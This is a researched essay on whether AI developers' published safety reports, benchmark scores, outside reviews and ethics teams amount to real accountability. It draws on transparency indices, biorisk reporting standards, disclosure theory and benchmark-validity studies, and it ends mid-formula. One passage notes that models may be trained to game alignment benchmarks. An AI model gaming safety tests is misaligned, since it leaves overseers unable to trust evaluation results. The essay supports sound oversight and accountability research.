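# Whether safety reports, benchmark results and ethics teams make AI developers accountable

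## What accountability means and what AI developers publish

Accountability means having to answer to someone for one's conduct. In artificial intelligence, it mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. These companies publish long documents about the tests they run on their models, report scores on standard sets of problems, and employ people to work on safety or ethics. They point to all of this as a sign that they answer for what they build. Outsiders often have little else to go on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. It is easy to establish whether a company has published a safety claim, harder to establish whether anyone independent could check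 it, and harder still to establish whether the company would face any consequences if it were false.

### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required every property holder to give a count of what he owned, and royal agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. By the late twentieth century people used the word instead for authorities answering to citizens, and its meaning had become vague. The Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition.

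On that definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it has done. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may suffer or benefit from the verdict. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the terms also apply to a company developing AI. The developer is the actor, and the forum could be a court, regulator, parliament, auditor or even a journalist.

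Bovens's definition allows the obligation to be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. The consequences can include fines or a ruined reputation, and they only have to be possible. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only investigate and recommend, and leave it to a parliament to put pressure on the minister. But the actor must give the account to a particular forum, which rules out propaganda and general public information, and must feel bound to give it "instead of being at liberty to provide any account whatsoever". A company that posts a document on its website, when it chooses and in whatever form it chooses, has not met either condition by doing so.

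Accountability needs transparency, because a forum cannot judge what it cannot see, but transparency is not enough, because nobody in particular has to look. Bovens mentions a case in which publication seems to have had some effect by itself, though the reports were written by inspectors rather than by the schools being judged. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet school principals increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

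A developer can be responsible, in the sense of being disposed to act well, without being accountable to anyone. Safety is also distinct from accountability, because it concerns what the models do and what people do with them. A conscientious developer may build a safe model without answering to anyone, and close supervision may not prevent a developer from building a dangerous one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of openness without accountability. It is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, released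 on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic made the change openly, and anyone could compare the two texts, but publication gave no reader the standing to demand a better reason or to hold the company to the old wording. A legislature can create that standing. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Where such a law applies, the statute creates the forum, whether or not the company agrees.

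### What developers offer as evidence

Safety reports come in several kinds. Researchers proposed the model card in 2018 as a short, readable document on what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. The system card also covers the product around the model. Meta made an early case for this, arguing that risk arises in the whole system. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, while Google relied mainly on model cards and Microsoft on "transparency notes", with no common structure that let readers compare them. For frontier models, model cards and system cards now largely overlap, as both describe a model's tests, limits and safeguards at its release. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer makes its case for how much risk its models and practices pose.

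The developer writes all of these and decides what goes in. OpenAI's system cards include results from outside testers such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but OpenAI publishes the cards. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public version and a private one. The company shared the private version with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In Bovens's terms, a safety report can supply information and part of the justification, but the company chooses which questions to answer.

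Control over benchmark results is more divided. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Outsiders often write the tasks, but the developer usually chooses which scores to announce and runs many of the tests itself. A good benchmark could help a forum pass judgement because it applies the same standard to every company. To judge the results, the forum would need details such as the precise test conditions and whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Brundage and colleagues point out that public material rarely provides these details. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also worries about benchmarks for alignment, which test whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend. It is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game these benchmarks.

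Ethics and safety staff are probably the hardest of these for an outsider to assess. The company hires them, sets their budget and can dismiss them. They may still act as a forum inside the company. Bovens describes hierarchies in which middle managers question the people below them and answer to the people above, while only those at the top answer to outsiders. A safety team that could question a product team and block its launch would meet most of the definition's requirements with respect to that product team. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy provided for roughly this kind of post, a Responsible Scaling Officer. But the safety team and the product team answer to the same chief executive, and the public may learn that such a post exists without learning what its holder objected to or whether anyone listened.

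### Evaluation, review and audit

Developers control much of this material, so accountability depends heavily on what outsiders add. People use several terms for this outside work as if they meant the same thing.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. The result may reveal little about how the company stores its models, uses them internally or decides to release them.

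A review is an outsider's assessment of the developer's own case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out one for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called the exercise "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only the company's report can find flaws in its argument but will struggle to find facts it left out.

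An audit is independent verification of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Without a standard, a company cannot fail, which is one reason to hesitate before calling the newest arrangements audits. In these, evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists certification to an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as "independent validation" of its risk frameworks. That standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so the certificate covers the management system and does not measure how dangerous a particular model is.

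In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability.

### How much a published item proves

A published item supports the belief that a company is accountable only so far as an unaccountable company would have been less likely to produce it. This is Bayes's theorem in words:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance that an accountable company produces the item ÷ chance that an unaccountable one does)

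As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 out of 200 companies are accountable. (Real accountability comes in degrees, but treating it as yes-or-no keeps the arithmetic simple.) If 90% of the accountable companies and 60% of the others publish a safety report, then 150 companies publish one, and 90 of those are accountable. Seeing a company's report therefore raises the probability that it is accountable from 50% to 60%.

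Now suppose that an outsider runs a check, which 80% of the accountable companies pass and 20% of the others. Of the 100 companies that pass, 80 are accountable, so passing raises the probability to 80% that a company is accountable. The check is much stronger evidence than the report, even though accountable companies were more likely to publish a report than to pass the check. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates, which is 4 to 1 for the check and only 3 to 2 for the report.

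With the same invented numbers, a missing report is more informative than a published one. Only 50 companies publish nothing, and 10 of those are accountable, so the probability that a company is accountable falls to 20% if it publishes nothing. Once most companies publish voluntarily, the most useful thing about the practice may be that it shows which ones don't. If a law required every company to publish, the existence of a report would no longer distinguish between them, although the legal duty might itself make them more accountable.

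Combining several items can also count the same evidence more than once. Three independent items, each with a ratio of 3 to 2, would raise a probability of 50% to about 77%. But a safety report, the benchmark scores printed in it and the safety team that drafted it are not independent, because they all come from one company, and a company prepared to produce one of them for show would probably produce the others for show too.

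An outside check is less useful when a company can easily arrange a pass. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their reviews, which experts have raised as a concern about independence. A company that can choose a lenient reviewer can raise the 20% in the example towards 80%, where a pass proves nothing.

### The main views

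Leading developers do not claim that publication is enough. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants to be "publicly accountable for the decisions we're making" but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and conclusions. Anthropic holds that such evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" but make it more verifiable. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for legislation and warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. OpenAI has also said that outside assessors should have "editorial independence".

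It is less clear how this will work in practice. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) also points out that Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm that will evaluate it, even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

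Advocates of auditing accept much of the developers' case for confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", because that has gone badly in other industries. They propose that auditors see the secret material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do.

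Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the focus on verification is premature because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and no settled methods exist for measuring that risk. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. The disagreement is partly about how far the comparison with accounting holds. Readers can rely on an auditor's verdict alone when the profession agrees on how to reach one, but otherwise they need to see the evidence, including some that the companies most want to keep private.

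Other critics see image management. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a CNBC report, reports the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI are using safety fears to promote a kind of regulation that could shield them from competition and liability. In the same account, Julie Andersen Hill, a scholar of bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, argues that evaluators resemble an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and may ignore what they find. A company can set up such a department without anyone's help. Hill says the developers seem to want someone to inspect their work and assure the public that all is well.

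Hill's deeper objection is that the proposed embedded evaluators could only investigate and report. Amodei had cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent. But a bank supervisor can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, confirms that evaluators have no veto, but thinks they can force the company to make an informed decision before release. Hill concedes that bank supervisors have missed major collapses and grown too close to the banks.

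Bovens's definition allows someone other than the evaluator to hold the power to impose consequences. An ombudsman who cannot impose sanctions still counts, as long as a parliament or someone else can act on the findings. Hill's objection is therefore strongest when nobody can act on the evaluator's findings.

Courts are one candidate for that role. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary safety standards already carry legal force in the United States through tort law, the law of civil wrongs, because courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not just by what was common. They cite a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though this was common practice, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend itself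 just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. The paper also argues that secrecy about testing and governance makes it hard to check safety claims or assign liability after harm, and it calls for far more documentation, backed by the courts. It acknowledges, in a comparison with nuclear power, that liability has a limit because the worst harms could exceed any industry's ability to compensate the victims.

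## Studies of what published safety reports contain

Several groups of researchers have studied what developers' published documents contain. In these content studies, researchers first list indicators, such as whether a company gives the amount of computing power it used to train a model, then collect the documents and score each indicator. Some studies score only whether the information is present, while others score how well a document supports its claims. In the better studies, two people score each item separately and the researchers report how often they agreed, because frequent disagreement would mean that the scores depend on the reader.

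The scorers do not check whether the claims in a document are true. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's statement that training its Llama 4 models caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, or none once Meta counted its clean energy. A scorer can confirm that Meta published these figures without knowing whether they are right. A company that invented its figures would score as well as one that measured them. Content studies can therefore identify missing, vague or unsupported claims, but they cannot show that a claim is true.

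### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index covers companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. Its 2025 edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and labour that go into a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people use it and what happens after release. Two researchers separately scored each of 13 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion.

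| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who compiled the 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 | +31 | company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | fell by less than 10 | company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new | researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | company |
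| Alibaba | 26 | new | researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | new | researchers |
| xAI | 14 | new | researchers |

The average was just under 41. The scores partly reflect how much effort a company put into the index. The researchers sent every company its initial scores, and the replies raised the average by almost 10 points. The seven companies that compiled their own reports averaged 54, against 25 for the six whose reports the researchers compiled. One reason for the gap is that a company can disclose new information in its own report. But the six companies that didn't compile one also seem to be less open in general. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log, they averaged 3.5 points, against 4.6 for the other seven.

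Companies disclosed least about what goes into a model and how it is used. They earned only 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data, 26% for computing power and 25% for usage data.

For safety, the most telling gap is that companies report more about what their models can do than about the harm they might cause. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three companies published evidence that their safeguards work. Only IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from the model having seen the answers. Wan and colleagues suggest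 that companies report less about risks because capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits.

### Why the average fell

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the research centre's own summary, reports that the average score fell by 17 points from its 2024 level of 58. Most of the fall came from scoring a different set of companies, so it does not show that the industry became much more secretive. The nine companies in both editions lost only 5 or 6 points on average. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which lowered the 2025 average by more than 8 points. The remaining 3 points or so came from the absence of companies that had scored above average in 2024.

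Even the decline of 5 or 6 points is hard to interpret, because the indicators changed too. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 unchanged, revised 36 and added 55. Some revisions made points harder to earn. For example, a company could once earn a point for a loose description of what its model can do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. To separate the effect of the changed indicators from a real decline, someone would have to score the 2024 documents against the 2025 list.

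Changes in individual disclosures are better evidence of decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company gave this information in 2025. Meta had published the type and number of chips it used, but in 2025 it gave only the type and the total hours of use. Some companies did become less open, but the headline figure greatly exaggerates the change.

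### What companies disclose after release

A report that a company publishes at release cannot cover what people later do with the model. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, studied reporting on this later period in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). Its researchers reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well 13 providers shared information on usage, effects on society, incidents and user feedback. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, the researchers divided these four practices into 19 activities, and the providers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

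The leading companies made significant progress in sharing usage information, but only moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations. The rest of the field made limited progress in reporting them. The public now knows more than ever about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms or serious incidents are. Providers report AI-generated or uploaded child sexual abuse material, but Partnership on AI found that the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown.

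The report also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. By Bovens's definition, this could improve accountability, because a regulator that receives a confidential report can ask questions and act on the answers, although the public would have to trust the regulator to do so.

### How well documents support their claims

The index gives credit for including information. Two studies presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead assessed whether documents support the claims they contain. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD principles. Of these, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

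These figures do not describe frontier developers in particular. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many companies' models. A hobbyist's model card and an academic test report are both very different from a 200-page system card. Mahule's range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims is almost exactly what would result from treating all 412 claims as independent. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and an author who supports one claim carefully will probably do the same for the next, so the true uncertainty is likely to be larger. The range also leaves out uncertainty about where to draw the line between good and partial support.

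Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* comes closer to frontier developers but uses a smaller sample, 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. Chaudhury tested whether a reader could verify each claim using only what the company had released alongside it. This was possible for 21% of the claims, or about 13. Most of the failures came from ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, or a lack of access to what a reader would need to repeat it. The percentage is rough because the sample is so small, and Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept. Still, it is striking that ambiguity is a leading problem, because companies could word their claims more clearly without revealing secrets about how they build their models.

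Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to make this work cheaper in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They built an automated system that searches the web for a model's documentation, has three language models grade each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and takes the majority grade. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. The models lost the most points on deception (148 of a possible 200 across all models), followed by hallucinations and child safety. Inconsistent section names also make the documents hard to compare. The researchers found 947 different names across five frontier developers' documents and 100 Hugging Face model cards, including 97 for information about usage alone.

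The scores deserve caution. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI at about 80%, while the transparency index gave it 14 out of 100. Both scores could be right, because the Atlas gives 45% of its weight to critical risks and safety evaluations, while the index covers training data, computing power and company practices in far more detail. The index also assessed xAI's older Grok 3 model. But the Atlas paper reports no comparison between the automated grades and human ones, and there is some reason to want one. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent as a search assistant, it found useful documents that people had missed, but it also returned material that only looked relevant, and telling the difference often took an expert.

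### A reporting standard for dangerous capabilities

General indicators reveal little about whether a company has described a particular safety test well enough for a specialist to judge it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for such descriptions, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities that could help someone build a weapon. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: what threat the test is relevant to, how the test works, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people score on it, and how the company interpreted the results. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The standard grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could pass if the company described it fully.

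Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three researchers had helped to write the standard. Two of them scored most of the tests separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and invited the companies to object.

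Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by any report, and seven were met by none. No report gave sample questions, a full account of how the testers had prompted the model, or a concrete result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Individual reports met fewer criteria than the reports combined. Even for its best-described test, the Gemini report at least partly met only five of 19 applicable criteria, and the Opus 4 report 11 of 23.

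Missing details of this kind can make it easy to miss how capable a model is, even when the company publishes its scores. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor, o1, a score of 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three.

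### One biological-risk claim, step by step

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, but biomedical researchers can apply to use it without Fable's strong biology safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model would reach CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a novel weapon. The lower threshold concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to do this.

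*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the card's main evidence. Teams used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports. No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic also described the model as prone to subtle failures of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was.

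This evidence on risk is mixed, so the conclusion depends on the cut-off. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have triggered it. If the best report had scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility, a reader would not know whether Anthropic should have concluded differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August records that the definition of the threshold had also changed recently.

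Other steps are no easier to check. Graders and participants estimated the time savings, and their estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that worked without the model. Readers who haven't seen the submitted reports can't regrade them to find out whether another panel would have been more alarmed.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous model's card, raises similar problems. It found that the card's conclusion about chemical and biological risk depended heavily on subjective judgements by what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. On an automated task involving RNA sequences, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens. By comparing token prices with researchers' wages, the reviewers estimated that the humans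 had two to ten times more resources. The comparison is crude, but the concern is reasonable, because a model that could do better with a larger budget would look safer than it is. Anthropic gave outsiders access to a version of Mythos 5.1 to examine other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological ones.

The reviewers nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2. Their agreement, like Mowshowitz's, is useful evidence that the conclusion follows from the published results, but it is little evidence that the results are right, because they all relied on Anthropic's account of them.

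### When silence should count against a company

If companies choose what to publish, readers might assume that anything a company leaves out is bad news. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that this suspicion can force companies to disclose everything, even when no law requires it.

Suppose 100 companies each have a safety score, spread evenly from 0 to 100. They can publish it or stay silent, but they can't lie. If all of them stay silent, readers will assume that each has the average score of 50. Any company with more than 50 then gains by publishing. Once those companies publish, the average among the silent ones is 25, so every company with more than 25 publishes too. This continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish, and readers can safely assume that a silent company has the worst possible score.

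The argument fails if readers cannot verify what companies publish, because a company with a score of 20 could then claim 90. Readers who realise this will discount all high scores, so an honest company with a score of 90 gains little by publishing, and readers have less reason to suspect companies that stay silent. The law partly restores the assumption that companies can't lie. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, points out that anti-fraud and consumer protection laws already punish false or misleading statements about AI. But these laws can only be enforced if someone discovers that a statement is false or misleading. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer protection agencies probably can't investigate misleading disclosures about training data, because they lack the expertise.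 The threat of liability may also encourage companies to disclose less, or to write so vaguely that nobody could prove their statements false.

The argument also fails if readers don't know whether the information exists, a case that the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose there are another 100 companies that never ran the safety test, and that they would also have averaged 50. They have nothing to publish, and companies with bad scores can now hide among them. A tested company will stay silent if its score is below the average that readers expect from a silent company. If *t* is the score at which publishing and silence are equally attractive, then about *t* tested companies stay silent, with an average score of *t*/2, alongside the 100 untested ones:

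*t* = (100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) ÷ (100 + *t*)

The solution is about 41, so 41 companies with poor results can keep them secret. Readers will treat each of these companies as if it had scored 41, even if it scored 5.

Readers of system cards often can't tell whether an unreported result exists. When no company reports how much its training data overlapped with a test, the companies may have measured the overlap and disliked the answer, or never measured it. A standard such as STREAM can help by listing what to look for, but a blank item on the checklist still doesn't show whether the company has a result. A missing or late system card is easier to notice than a result missing from a published one.

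The transparency index gives some evidence that disclosure depends on the audience. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that also sell to consumers and 22.5 for the two that mainly serve consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risks and may have the staff to ask about them. However, the groups are small, and Amazon scored only 39 despite selling mainly to businesses.

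### Developers' reasons for withholding detail

Disclosure also has drawbacks, which the simple version of the theory leaves out. In the transparency index, Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators because that information was proprietary. Google was more specific. It argued that details about training data could help someone poison that data, and that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help rivals or attackers work out how it builds its models. Developers also worry that a full account of a biological test could help someone misuse a model.

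The trade-secret argument is plausible for some information. IBM and Writer published what their models cost to build, about $10 million and $7–8 million, so disclosure is possible. But the companies whose models probably used the most computing power disclose the least about it, and they may lose more by disclosing it. The security argument also has some merit, though less than companies sometimes suggest. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think this level of detail weakens security little or not at all.

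Neither argument explains many of the omissions Reed and colleagues found. It is hard to see how a terrorist or a competitor would benefit from human test scores that the test's makers have already published, or from a clear statement of what result would change the company's mind. Companies may also have reasons they are less eager to give. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers usually write these reports to tight commercial deadlines, so some omissions may just come from haste.

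When publishing sensitive details would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report, so that readers don't have to take the company's word. For a private benchmark, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example question with any hazardous parts removed, as OpenAI has done. The Opus 4 report described one private benchmark as 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to plan a complicated process or just recall facts.

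## Tests of whether benchmark results measure safety

Suppose a company reports that its new model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in a safety benchmark. To conclude that the company acts responsibly, a reader has to make three inferences: that the score reflects a real property of the model, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests; that the model will behave the same way when people use it; and that its good behaviour comes from responsible practice at the company. A reader who was 80% confident in each inference, assuming the ones before it held, would be only 51% confident in the conclusion. People also make these inferences outside system cards. For example, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies partly on benchmark scores.

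Before making any of these inferences, a reader also needs to know whether the published number is a fair result.

### Whether the score is a fair result

Companies usually train many versions of a model, and they can test all of them and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena is a popular public ranking where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the more helpful one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

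Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant deserves a rating of 1,200, but luck in the voting typically moves the measured rating up or down by 20 points (one standard deviation). A company that tests one variant gets 1,200 on average. The best of two variants averages about 1,211, the best of ten about 1,231 and the best of 27 about 1,240. On the site's scale, a lead of 31 points means winning about 54% of votes against a rival instead of 50%.

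In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points, which corresponds to winning 64% of votes. Luck alone would have to move ratings by about 65 points to produce that gain, so the gain is more plausible when the variants really differ. In that case, part of it is genuine, because the company releases a model that voters prefer. But the researchers also submitted their own variants to the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even when its variants were identical or nearly so.

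Chatbot Arena measures what voters like, which may have little to do with safety, but choosing the best of many scores can inflate safety benchmark results in the same way. A company can choose among prompts and whole benchmarks as well as versions of its model. Testing many versions is a normal part of development. A company can remove the inflation caused by luck by testing its chosen version once more and publishing the new result, whatever it is. Readers can't tell whether a company did this unless it reports how many versions it tested and when it made its choice.

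Outsiders usually can't repeat the test either. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each came with a few settings needed to re-run the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers and the "temperature", which controls how random they are. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the scores. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks with many steps, none of the scores came with the test plan or the limits on the model. Such limits can make a model look safer than it is, as with the token budget in the RNA test of Mythos 5.1.

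In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party had published results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' results included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' results included an average of 16.6% of them, which is also poor. These figures describe the records that Reuel and colleagues collected, so a setting that a company mentioned only in an appendix may count as missing.

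Outsiders rarely replicate developers' scores. The 180 pairs come from a collection of almost 50,000, and 98.2% of that collection had results from only one party. That party was often an outsider, especially for safety. Results reported only by the developer made up 15.1% of the total for agentic benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

When several organisations did report the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases, or 51.9%. The rate was only 7.2% across the wider set of models and benchmarks with more than one reporting party. Some disagreement is chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two identical runs will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Real runs usually vary less, because models get many questions consistently right or wrong. Different settings can explain other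 gaps, so a difference between two scores does not show that a developer exaggerated. Someone needs to find out why the scores differ, and the missing settings make that difficult.

### From a score to a property

Even a fair, repeatable score may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe a trait such as personality directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found widespread problems in how the benchmarks' creators defined the property, chose the tasks and scored the answers.

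A benchmark of requests that really are dangerous looks valid on its face, but it may cover too little of what safety involves. If every request concerns drugs or explosives, the score is weak evidence of whether the model will help with a cyberattack. It is also weak evidence of how the model responds to disguised requests if the benchmark contains only blunt ones.

Comparisons with other tests provide further checks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics, for which there are many benchmarks. If they all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). The benchmarks should also be able to separate mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest model of this treats each score as a mixture:

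score = (how strongly the benchmark depends on the property × how much of the property the model has) + error

Researchers cannot observe a model's safety directly, so they estimate it from how scores on different benchmarks correlate. Above all, a safety benchmark needs discriminant validity, which means that it does not simply track a different property. Without it, the benchmark may only measure how capable a model is.

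Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on dozens of models. They first combined each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks into a single capability score, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between models. They then calculated how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. For *n* models, if *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

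1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

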